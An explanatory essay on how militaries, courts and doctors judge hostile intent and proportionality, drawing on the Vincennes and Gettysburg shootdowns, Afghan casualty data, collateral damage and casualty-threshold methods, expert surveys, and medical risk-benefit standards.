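On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry and compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments on it.

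Iran and Iraq were at war, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft hit USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, American commanders received revised rules of engagement and were reminded that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July 1988, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from USS Vincennes, and the ship was fighting them when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas.

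| Time (UTC) | What the ship's data recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away | The crew soon labels it "unidentified assumed hostile" |
| 06:49–06:50 | It flies towards the ship, sending a civilian code | The crew begins radio warnings; an operator reports a military code and calls it an F-14 |
| 06:51 | It is 28 miles away | The captain proposes to fire at 20 miles; headquarters agrees but tells the ship to warn first |
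| 06:52 | It climbs through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | It is about 15 miles away and still climbing | An operator reports that it is descending, and the captain decides to fire |
| 06:54 | Missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05 |

The first serious error was in identifying the aircraft. The operator selected it on a screen but left the IFF equipment reading replies from around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The operator attributed a military code to the airliner, which never sent one. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground in that area. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, so its position did not match the timetable.

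The crew also misread the aircraft's behaviour. The captain noticed that it was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor and thought this unusual for an airliner, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. In the last half-minute an operator reported that the aircraft was losing height, but the operator's own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without looking at the altitude on the console in front of him. The large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude.

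Fogarty thought the operator might have confused range with altitude. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had concluded this independently. If they had all relied on the same shouted report, their agreement added no evidence. Several people later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

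The warnings were a poor test of the aircraft's intent. The ship sent some on a military frequency and the rest on the civilian distress frequency, which the pilot was probably too busy to monitor just after take-off. Those sent on the civilian frequency also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. A month earlier, another American ship, USS Halyburton, had challenged a British Airways flight near Dubai. The flight's pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

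The crew's recent experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. These figures did not reflect overall traffic, because crews challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week. The inquiry counted ten civilian flights scheduled from Bandar Abbas that day, while the U.S. Department of Defense report records 25 two-fighter patrols from there in the first half of June, or about two a day. The gun battle made a fighter more likely than usual, since Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April, but it did not make the scheduled airliner any less likely to appear.

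Fogarty and his superiors all defended the captain's decision, but they disagreed about what had caused it. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error had been decisive, because the captain had so little time and so many other reasons for suspicion. Crowe himself had relied on false reports when he first announced the shooting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor.

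### USS Gettysburg and the American fighters

Whereas the Vincennes crew misreported accurate sensor data, the crew of another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, trusted some equipment that was faulty. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed about 100 feet from the second jet.

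The Navy published a redacted investigation in December 2025. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023. It adds that the Houthis responded to American air strikes that night sooner than the Navy had expected. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the returning jets "unknown" and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

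TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, but that the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night. A missing friendly code is weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is faulty. A cruise missile never sends a friendly code, so if working equipment misses the code of one friendly aircraft in 100, a missing code multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If faulty equipment misses half of the friendly codes, a missing code only doubles the odds. An operator who believes that the faulty equipment works will therefore be far too confident that the aircraft is a missile.

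Other sources of information were also weak. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch was changing and that many of those on duty did not understand the plan for the returning jets. The Gettysburg had not helped plan the strikes and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

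The investigators blamed people as well as the equipment. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their conclusion that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not challenge one another's mistakes. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

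The Gettysburg investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas Fogarty had called the decision on the Vincennes prudent. The facts differed, but so did the investigators' approach. Fogarty mainly considered what the captain's crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators considered all the information available to the captain, and whether he could have known about the faults and reduced the risk from them. "Reasonable" is also a standard, and whether a decision meets it depends on how much the commander ought to have checked.

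### Checkpoints, night raids and air strikes in Afghanistan

These two cases show how a judgement can fail, but not how often. The best figures for Afghanistan come from the United Nations mission there, which in 2008 began sorting civilian deaths by type of operation. The Harvard clinic compiled the mission's annual reports and added about 50 interviews with serving soldiers, veterans, journalists and other experts. The figures below include deaths caused by American, other international and Afghan government forces.

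| Year | Air strikes | Checkpoints, convoys and other force protection | Searches, including night raids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 552 | 41 | Not recorded |
| 2009 | 359 | 36 | 98 |
| 2010 | 171 | 45 | 80 |
| 2011 | 187 | 38 | 63 |
| 2012 | 126 | 14 | 54 |
| 2013 | 118 | 31 | 37 |

The total is 2,050 deaths, about 70% of the civilian deaths that the mission attributed to government forces and their allies over those years. The Taliban and other opponents of the government killed more civilians. Nobody has published how many deaths came from wrong judgements of hostile intent, and some deaths in the table had other causes.

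American military studies suggest that judgements about hostile acts and intent played an important part in civilian casualties. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reported that the "vast majority" of civilian casualties occurred in engagements based on self-defence. A 2013 Defense Department study found that the primary cause of civilian casualties was misidentification, often because forces mistakenly perceived hostile intent. A Human Rights Watch study cited by Gaston found that the air strikes with the most civilian casualties were those that forces justified by an immediate threat to troops on the ground.

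Such studies classify an attack as self-defence partly on the basis of the shooter's own explanation. A 2010 military study found that American forces had claimed self-defence in cases where the need for force was disputed. The category may therefore include attacks that soldiers would have justified differently under other rules.

Commanders responded to the deaths with tactical directives, which tell troops how to apply the rules of engagement in a particular conflict. These covered checkpoints, convoys, night raids and air strikes. Deaths from air strikes fell by 79% between 2008 and 2013. The steepest fall came by 2010, when the number of international troops was still rising, so their later withdrawal cannot explain it. Deaths at checkpoints and around convoys showed no such clear trend. In its own study, NATO reported that all civilian casualties caused by international forces fell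 by 83% from 2008 to 2014. It credited its efforts to reduce harm, though the withdrawal probably contributed in the later years.

The American definition of hostile intent did not change during this period, and the unclassified parts of the directives did not discuss it explicitly. Commanders seem to have reduced the harm by changing how troops operated, without making the term more precise. The clinic credits the directives with reducing harm but still wants a narrower definition of "imminent", partly because a directive lapses when the conflict it was written for ends.

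Tighter limits may also put soldiers at risk. A British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules on self-defence created "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". This is one soldier's view, and it cannot be tested with the civilian casualty figures.

### Experiments on threat judgement

Psychologists can repeat a simulated shooting in a laboratory with more time or a different target, which investigators cannot do after a real one. Much of this research concerns police shootings. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Joshua Correll and colleagues asked students to play a simple video game with photographs of Black and white men who held either a gun or a harmless object. Players pressed one button to shoot an armed man and another to spare an unarmed one. They shot armed men faster if the men were Black and spared unarmed men faster if they were white. When the researchers shortened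 the time limit, players mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

Keith Payne found a similar effect of time pressure in *Prejudice and Perception* (2001). He showed people a Black or white face for a moment, then a picture of a gun or a tool. When they had half a second to identify the object, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

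The rule in these experiments was clear, since a man either held a gun or did not. The errors therefore came from perception and haste, not from a vague term. Training may reduce them. In *Across the Thin Blue Line* (2007), Correll and colleagues compared police officers with members of the public in the same kind of game. Both groups' reaction times differed with the man's race, but only the public needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one.

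People taking these tests press a button in safety, while a soldier deciding at a checkpoint may be in danger. The tests also last about a second, whereas the captain of the Vincennes had several minutes. The results are therefore better evidence that expectations affect what people see under time pressure than of how often soldiers make such mistakes.

### Errors of perception and disagreements about the term

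If the shooter would have held fire had he known the truth, the fault lay in his perception rather than in the term. The captain of the Vincennes would not have fired at an aircraft he knew to be a climbing airliner, and the captain of the Gettysburg would not have fired at jets he knew to be American. Soldiers at a checkpoint would not have shot at a speeding car if they had known that the driver was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. A more precise definition would not have prevented these errors, because the attacks that the two captains believed they faced would probably have met even a narrow test of imminence.

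Some shootings in Afghanistan are harder to classify. Gaston asked a former senior American commander, who led training there, whether troops raiding a house at night could treat a woman who shone a light on them as showing hostile intent. "You bet it is," the commander replied, and gave two reasons. The first, that soldiers wearing night-vision goggles cannot tell a man from a woman, is a problem of perception. The second was that the light showed the enemy where the soldiers were. That would still be true if the soldiers knew who she was and that she only wanted to see who was breaking in, so whether it makes her act hostile depends on what the term means.

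After the man with the jerry can was shot, according to the journalist, the troops asked for permission to shoot whoever came to collect the body, on the theory that collecting it would show hostile intent. Their superiors refused. The troops already knew what that person would be doing, so the disagreement was at least partly about what "hostile intent" allowed.

A broad term can also make errors of perception more harmful. If soldiers are allowed to fire earlier in a suspected attack, they will often have had less time to give a warning. A narrower term would make them wait, which gives an innocent person more chance to stop or explain, but also gives an attacker more chance to strike.

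In the Vincennes case, guidance separate from the rules of engagement also told crews in the Gulf to identify "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe argued that even without the false F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He thought the captain could suspect a link with the gunboats "until proved otherwise". A civilian pilot unaware of the warnings had little chance of disproving it. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Central Command ordered a correction to the separate guidance.

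## When force is proportionate

Soldiers who have judged an act to be hostile must still decide how much force to use. Rules of engagement and humanitarian law both require proportionate force, but "proportionate" has two meanings. In self-defence, force is proportionate if it is no greater than the defender needs to stop the threat. In an attack on a military target, force is proportionate if the civilian harm the attacker expects is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.

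### Self-defence and attack

The US Standing Rules of Engagement allow a response in self-defence to exceed the hostile act in means and intensity, as long as its nature, duration and scope do not go beyond what the situation requires. Troops under rifle fire may therefore fire back with a machine gun, but they must stop once the threat ends.

The rule of proportionality in attack comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack if they come to expect excessive harm. The United States has never ratified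 the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the proportionality rule as customary law that binds every state.

Suppose a gunman on the roof of a block of flats fires at a patrol, and only an air strike can stop him. The strike may be no more force than the patrol needs to defend itself, yet the harm to forty residents may be excessive. Conversely, suppose an air force drops ten bombs on an isolated enemy barracks when two would have destroyed it. It has used more force than it needed, but the attack does not breach Article 51 if no civilians are nearby.

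Many constitutional courts combine both ideas when they review a law or policy that restricts a right. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) describes the three steps of this proportionality analysis. A court asks whether the measure serves its goal, whether a less harmful measure would serve it equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. Humanitarian lawyers traditionally apply only the last step to attacks. But in 2006, Israel's Supreme Court applied all three to targeted killings, so the army also had to consider whether it could arrest the suspect instead.

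### Lives and military advantage have no common unit

In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's bombing campaign there. In one easy case it described, bombing a refugee camp is prohibited when the camp's only military significance is that people in it are knitting socks for soldiers. In another, a farmer ploughing nearby does not by itself rule out a strike on an ammunition dump. The committee said most cases are harder because the comparison of military advantage with civilian harm is "often between unlike quantities and values".

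We can write the proportionality rule as a formula. Let *H* be the expected civilian harm and *A* the anticipated military advantage. An attack is disproportionate when *H* is greater than *c* × *A*, where *c* is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Nobody has defined a unit of advantage. Some attacks save soldiers' lives, which can be counted, but others cut a supply road or break up a headquarters. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who calls *c* a coefficient, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "Nobody can actually say what this number should be".

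Attackers also have to estimate *H* and *A*, and the treaty does not specify how. Suppose intelligence officers think there is a 70% chance that five civilians are in a building and a 30% chance that 40 are, and that a strike would kill everyone inside. The average number of deaths is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 40, or 15.5, while the most likely number is five and the worst case is 40. A commander could reasonably base an estimate of *H* on any of the three. *A* is uncertain too, because it depends on whether the target is there, whether the weapon will work and how quickly the enemy can replace what it loses.

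The ICTY committee listed other questions that the rule leaves open, including what to count and over what time and area. Bombing a power station may stop a hospital's water pumps a week later. The period also affects the military advantage, because destroying one bridge may achieve little unless the attacker also destroys the next two. Gillard (2018), in *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments*, finds agreement that the right unit for assessing proportionality is neither a single strike nor a whole campaign, which still leaves a wide range. The ICRC has warned that some recent interpretations define the advantage more and more broadly while ignoring long-term harm to civilians.

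Another open question is how much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians. For part of the 1999 campaign, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, where crews might not be able to check a target with the naked eye. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying out of reach of air defences, but said commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

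The committee did not expect a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander to weigh lives against military gains in the same way. It proposed the judgement of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, and expected such commanders to agree in many clear cases but not in close ones.

### Collateral damage estimation

Armed forces have better methods for estimating civilian harm than for valuing a military advantage. Collateral damage estimation is a procedure for predicting what a particular weapon will do to the people and objects around a target. The American version, in the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), has five levels. Broadly, an analyst uses tables of weapon effects to find which civilian buildings are close enough to be damaged. If there are any, the analyst checks whether a different weapon, fuse or direction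 of attack would spare them. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties among the people still at risk.

In simplified form, the casualty estimate multiplies the affected area by its population density and by a casualty factor, the share of people there whom the weapon is likely to harm. If a strike affects 500 square metres of housing with four people per 100 square metres, 20 people are at risk, and a casualty factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of five. If refugees have moved in and doubled the population, the estimate should be ten, but it will stay at five until someone updates the table.

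The Joint Staff requires commanders to apply the method when they evaluate proportionality, but treats the resulting estimate as only one part of that judgement. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its own method a "decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework".

It is unclear how accurate the estimates are. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the planners had used old census figures. He also said that the military never checked predicted deaths against actual ones, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. A Pentagon spokesman replied that it was generally impractical to measure a single estimation tool's contribution because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, disagreed, saying that predicted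 and actual harm differed.

An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 did far more harm than expected. The target was two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building. According to the Defense Department, the bomb also set off explosives that the group had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. Because Article 51 concerns expected harm, the number of deaths does not by itself make the strike unlawful. A further question, under Article 57, is whether the attackers had done enough to find out who was there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days.

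### Casualty thresholds

A non-combatant casualty value, or cut-off value, is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs approval from someone more senior. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel who headed a drone operations cell in 2001, traces the idea to the first night of the war in Afghanistan that year. Gersten's team had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar by drone, with four other people. The team believed the four were bodyguards, but a military lawyer thought they might be civilians and stopped the strike. US Central Command then held a conference to set acceptable numbers in advance. According to Gersten, this was partly to stop lawyers from raising such objections.

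The president and senior commanders set these values according to the campaign and the target. The value was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Gersten said the value was typically zero for a low-level enemy commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. An officer who expected a strike to exceed the value had to ask a higher commander, the defence secretary or the president.

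The value therefore determines who may approve an attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which adapts the value to score language models' choices in simulated strikes, describes it as "not a legal standard". If the value is five, an officer has the authority to approve a strike that will probably kill four civilians, but that harm is almost certainly excessive if the target is an empty lorry. If the value is zero, a strike that will probably kill one civilian needs higher approval, even though it may be lawful if it destroys a missile about to hit a city.

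A casualty value also leaves out injuries and damage to homes, which Article 51 includes. An attacker who uses one must still look for a less harmful method. The ICRC says that incidental civilian harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive.

Finally, the value applies to each strike separately. A thousand strikes with four expected civilian deaths each would all stay under a limit of five but together kill about 4,000 civilians. Lawyers disagree about how to treat such totals. In the *Kupreškić* case, judges at the ICTY suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might breach the law through their cumulative effect. The committee on the NATO bombing responded that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because the total casualties are high.

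The Pentagon stopped using casualty values in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. Garlasco agreed that a limit is of little use if nobody can trust the estimate it applies to. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the limit of zero prolonged the war against Islamic State and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said that harm fell when commanders set low values. None of them offered figures to settle the matter. Gersten recalled that General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, had approved every request to exceed the value, which suggests that the limit sometimes delayed attacks more than it prevented them.

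Israel's thresholds for civilian deaths in Gaza are a more recent and more disputed example. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that early in the war the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas fighter, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had kept to the law. It also said officers weigh the expected advantage against civilian harm for each target, and do not attack when the harm would be excessive.

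The reports and the army's reply could both be accurate. If the figure of 20 only determined who could approve a strike, officers might still have weighed each target. If they treated it as an allowance, they would have accepted the same harm for a low-ranking fighter as for a man about to launch an attack. They would then have skipped the comparison that Article 51 requires. Only the records of individual decisions could show which they did. Even as a limit on an officer's authority, 20 is very high for a junior fighter, whose death usually brings little military advantage.

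### How far experts agree

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested how reliably people apply the rule. The researchers recruited 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American laypeople. Because there is no correct number of deaths to mark the answers against, they measured whether people agreed with one another, whether people responded to the value of the target, and whether irrelevant details influenced them.

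Every participant read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Those who accepted that a target was legitimate then chose one of four answers about civilian deaths: permit the attack only if it put nobody's life at risk, permit it whatever the number of deaths, name a maximum, or say that they could not give a reasoned answer. The researchers varied the order of the attacks and whether they were set in the future or the past. They also showed some participants a number beforehand to test for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it.

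The experts seemed to understand the principle. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) reports that academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than laypeople did. The experts also permitted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, whereas laypeople gave almost the same numbers for both.

However, their numbers varied widely. For the headquarters, academics who named a maximum gave a median of 125 deaths, with a gap of 450 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The officers' median was 50, with a gap of 183. The officers' answers were closer together in absolute terms, but in both groups the gap was more than three and a half times the median.

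These figures can be used to estimate roughly how often two experts would disagree about a real proposal. Nobody can name a maximum below zero, so the academics' 75th percentile must be at least 450. If an attack on the headquarters would kill 300 civilians, at least a quarter of these academics would permit it and about half or more would forbid it. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter of the officers who named a number would permit an attack that would kill 150, and about half or more would forbid it.

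Academics were no less prone to bias than laypeople, and the project's summary lists anchoring and order effects among the biases that affect experts' judgements of proportionality. The researchers found no significant bias among officers, although a small bias might not show up in a group of 234. American academics and officers permitted more deaths than those from other countries, and agreed less with one another.

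Participants had only a short description of each attack, while a commander may have intelligence reports, a staff and a lawyer. Some of the spread in their answers may therefore come from different guesses about what destroying the headquarters would achieve, and a fuller description might reduce it. The results are also consistent with the ICTY committee's prediction about clear cases, because people who name very different maximums can still agree that an attack on a headquarters may go ahead if it will kill one civilian.

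Better information would probably not remove the whole disagreement. In an earlier study, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave 331 lawyers and legal academics one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing, which combined four levels of military importance with four levels of harm. The experts were more likely to find the plan proportionate when its goal was more important or its harm smaller, but their judgments also differed by political outlook. The Israel Democracy Institute puts the probability of judging a given operation proportionate at 90.9% for "hawks", 78.1% for "centrists" and 52.1% for "doves".

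Hawks and doves responded to changes in the facts in much the same way, so politics seems to have affected only how willing they were to approve any plan. The link between politics and approval is a correlation, since the researchers could not assign people their politics, but it still suggests that people with the same facts apply different values of *c*.

### Responses to the disagreement

*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. One might then ask whether a commander showed compassion and practical wisdom and took the civilians' lives seriously, rather than whether 60 deaths were too many. This fits how armies train officers, but it protects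 civilians less, because two conscientious commanders may still accept very different numbers of civilian deaths.

Lawyers have mostly defended the rule by giving more weight to precautions. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, accepts that experts do not agree on a number and would focus on what the military does before it decides to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. An investigator can check whether planners looked for a smaller weapon or waited until a school had closed, without having to decide what a life is worth. An experiment in the institute's project offers some indirect support. People gave constitutional rights more protection when they focused on whether a measure was necessary than when they weighed its benefits against its harms. But precautions can't replace weighing the harm, because after planners have chosen the smallest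 suitable weapon and the best time, someone must still decide whether the remaining harm is excessive.

*Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule* (Sari, 2025) defends the standard as a compromise that states could accept. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, some opposed any such rule because it would in effect permit civilian deaths, and others found the draft too uncertain. A third group thought a complete ban on incidental harm was unrealistic, since soldiers and civilians are often close together. The states agreed on the present wording once they tied it to the duty to take precautions. Sari argues that armies would ignore a rule if obeying it meant losing the war.

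Sari is replying to Luigi Daniele, who has proposed an interpretation that would work more like a rule. According to Sari, Daniele holds that civilian harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack, so an attack that would affect at least as many civilians and civilian objects as military objectives would be unlawful whatever its advantage. This test would be easier to check than "excessive", but it would forbid an attack on a single rocket launcher about to fire on a town if one civilian stood beside it. Sari rejects the interpretation as contrary to the treaty and to what states do.

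Specialists also disagree about whose judgement should count. Janina Dill surveyed ordinary people about proportionality in war, and critics pointed out how much military context the respondents lacked. Dill replied in Just Security that weighing human life against military gain is a moral judgement, not a technical military one, and that civilian leaders make it in some armed forces. The critics agreed in *A Reply to Janina Dill*, also in Just Security, that it is important to understand how civilians view such harm. If Dill is right, military training can improve estimates of *H* and *A* but gives officers no special authority over *c*.

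Experience may nevertheless make people more consistent. In *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, Anne van Aaken and Roee Sarel (2025) gave administrative judges, law students and other students differently worded descriptions of legal cases. The wording had very little effect on the judges' constitutional proportionality analysis, though the same judges were susceptible to other behavioural effects in unrelated decisions. Van Aaken and Sarel attribute the judges' resistance to framing to legal training and expertise. However, the judges were reviewing legal acts, not choosing how many people an attack may kill. Judges who resist framing can also disagree with each other. If one judge's limit were always ten deaths and another's always 500, the wording would affect neither of them, but they would still decide most of the difficult cases differently.

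## When a treatment or its risk is proportionate

Doctors also weigh harm against benefit, but in ordinary treatment both fall on the same person, who can often say how much each matters. Laws and guidelines use the idea of proportion in at least four medical settings: ordinary treatment, research on human subjects, life support, and the restraint of people who cannot make a decision for themselves.

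### A treatment's benefit and its risk

In ordinary care, French law prohibits medical acts that expose a patient to "disproportionate risks in relation to the expected benefit". The Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, quotes this general test from the public health code in *Décision n° 517067* (2026). Like the rule on attacks, the test requires comparing two quantities but doesn't specify how.

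In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a way to make one common version of the comparison exact. Suppose a doctor isn't sure whether a patient has a disease and must decide whether to treat it. Let *p* be the probability of disease, *B* the net benefit of treating a patient who has it, and *H* the harm of treating one who does not. The calculation has the same form as the one for the soldier and the shepherd. Treatment is worthwhile on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, so the doctor should treat when

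*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If *H* is 2 and *B* is 8, the threshold is 2/10, or 20%. If *H* is 4 and *B* is still 8, the threshold rises to 4/12, or about 33%.

Suppose a patient has a 25% chance of having a blood clot in the lung, and the treatment is a drug that can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who sets *H* at 2 will recommend the drug, but a patient whose brother died of a bleed may set *H* at 4 and refuse it. They agree about the probability of a clot and about what every word means, but they still disagree about how much weight to give *H*, and a more accurate scan could not show whose value is right.

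The patient should help set those weights. The doctor knows better how often the drug causes bleeding and how often an untreated clot kills, but the patient knows better how bad it would be to live with the effects of a bleed. Only the ratio of *H* to *B* affects the threshold, so someone has to compare the two but doesn't need an absolute unit of harm.

We know the frail woman has an aneurysm, so the uncertainty in her case is about how the operation will turn out. Suppose she can expect two good years without surgery, and that surgery has a one-in-ten chance of killing her and otherwise adds three months. On average she gains 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 months, and loses 0.1 × 24, or 2.4 months, so the expected gain is slightly larger than the expected loss. But this calculation treats every month as equally valuable. If she most wants to attend a wedding next month, she has good reason to refuse,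 because surgery puts that month at risk and adds only later ones.

Doctors do not always apply the same ratio either. *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment*, an online survey about critically ill patients, found that some respondents required different chances of survival, and accepted different risks of disability, for themselves, their relatives and their patients. It compares this with earlier research in which surgeons were more likely to recommend an operation to a patient than to choose it for themselves.

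### Reasonable and minimal risk in research

In medical research, participants bear the risk, while much of the benefit may go to future patients. The US Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal departments, requires a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) to approve a study before it begins. *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (eCFR) requires the board to find that risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge the study may produce.

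The board must also find that the researchers have minimised the risks, for example by using procedures that patients are already undergoing for their own treatment. Like the duty to take precautions in attack, this requirement is easier to check than the weighing of harms against benefits. A participant's injury and a gain in knowledge have no common unit, and the participant's preferences cannot supply one because other people receive much of the benefit. The board therefore decides whether the study is acceptable, and each person then decides whether to join.

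A second test determines how much protection research participants get. Research is "minimal risk" if the expected harm and discomfort are no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet "in daily life" or in routine examinations. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* explains that researchers may be able to modify or omit consent for certain minimal-risk studies, and that some riskier studies on children need approval from a national panel.

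CTSpedia also discusses whose daily life the definition refers to. If it means the participant's own, a board could allow more risk for a child who lives beside a dangerous road than for a child from a quiet suburb. Using the life of an average healthy child avoids that unfairness. The board must still decide which ordinary activities to compare the study with, because car journeys and rugby games are both part of daily life for many children but are not equally dangerous.

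Seema Shah and colleagues studied how review boards apply these categories to research on children. In 2002 they telephoned 188 randomly selected chairs of American boards and asked them to classify specific procedures. Of the chairs, 81% called a single blood draw minimal risk. But only 23% called an allergy skin test minimal risk, while 43% called it a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than a minor increase. Two chairs picked at random would have put the skin test in the same category about a third of the time.

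The chairs answered questions by telephone, whereas a real board reads a detailed protocol and discusses it. Some may also have disagreed because they did not know how often skin tests cause serious reactions, not because of the definition. But the category affects what researchers may do to a child, so one board may approve a study that another would reject under the same regulation.

### Futile and potentially inappropriate life support

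Life support creates the hardest disputes about proportion, because stopping it usually means the patient dies. In *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), five critical care societies distinguished two terms that doctors had often treated as the same. They reserved "futile" for treatments that "simply cannot accomplish their intended physiologic goal", and said clinicians should not provide them. They called a treatment "potentially inappropriate" if it has "at least some chance" of achieving what the patient wants from it, but clinicians think other ethical considerations justify withholding it.

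Antibiotics are futile against a virus. A ventilator that keeps a permanently unconscious person alive is not futile in this sense, because it does what it is supposed to do. Doctors who want to stop it must argue that the result is not worth having, or not worth the suffering or resources involved.

The narrow definition followed a long dispute over a broader one. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen tried to turn futility from a standard into something closer to a rule. They proposed that doctors regard a treatment as futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases, merely preserved permanent unconsciousness, or could not end a patient's total dependence on intensive care.

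*Expensive care?* describes the proposal as a threshold of less than a 1% chance of success, but 100 consecutive failures don't show that a treatment falls below that threshold. If a treatment works in 3% of cases, the chance of 100 failures in a row is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% level of confidence, a run of 100 failures is compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%. To show at that level that the rate is below 1%, doctors would need 299 consecutive failures.

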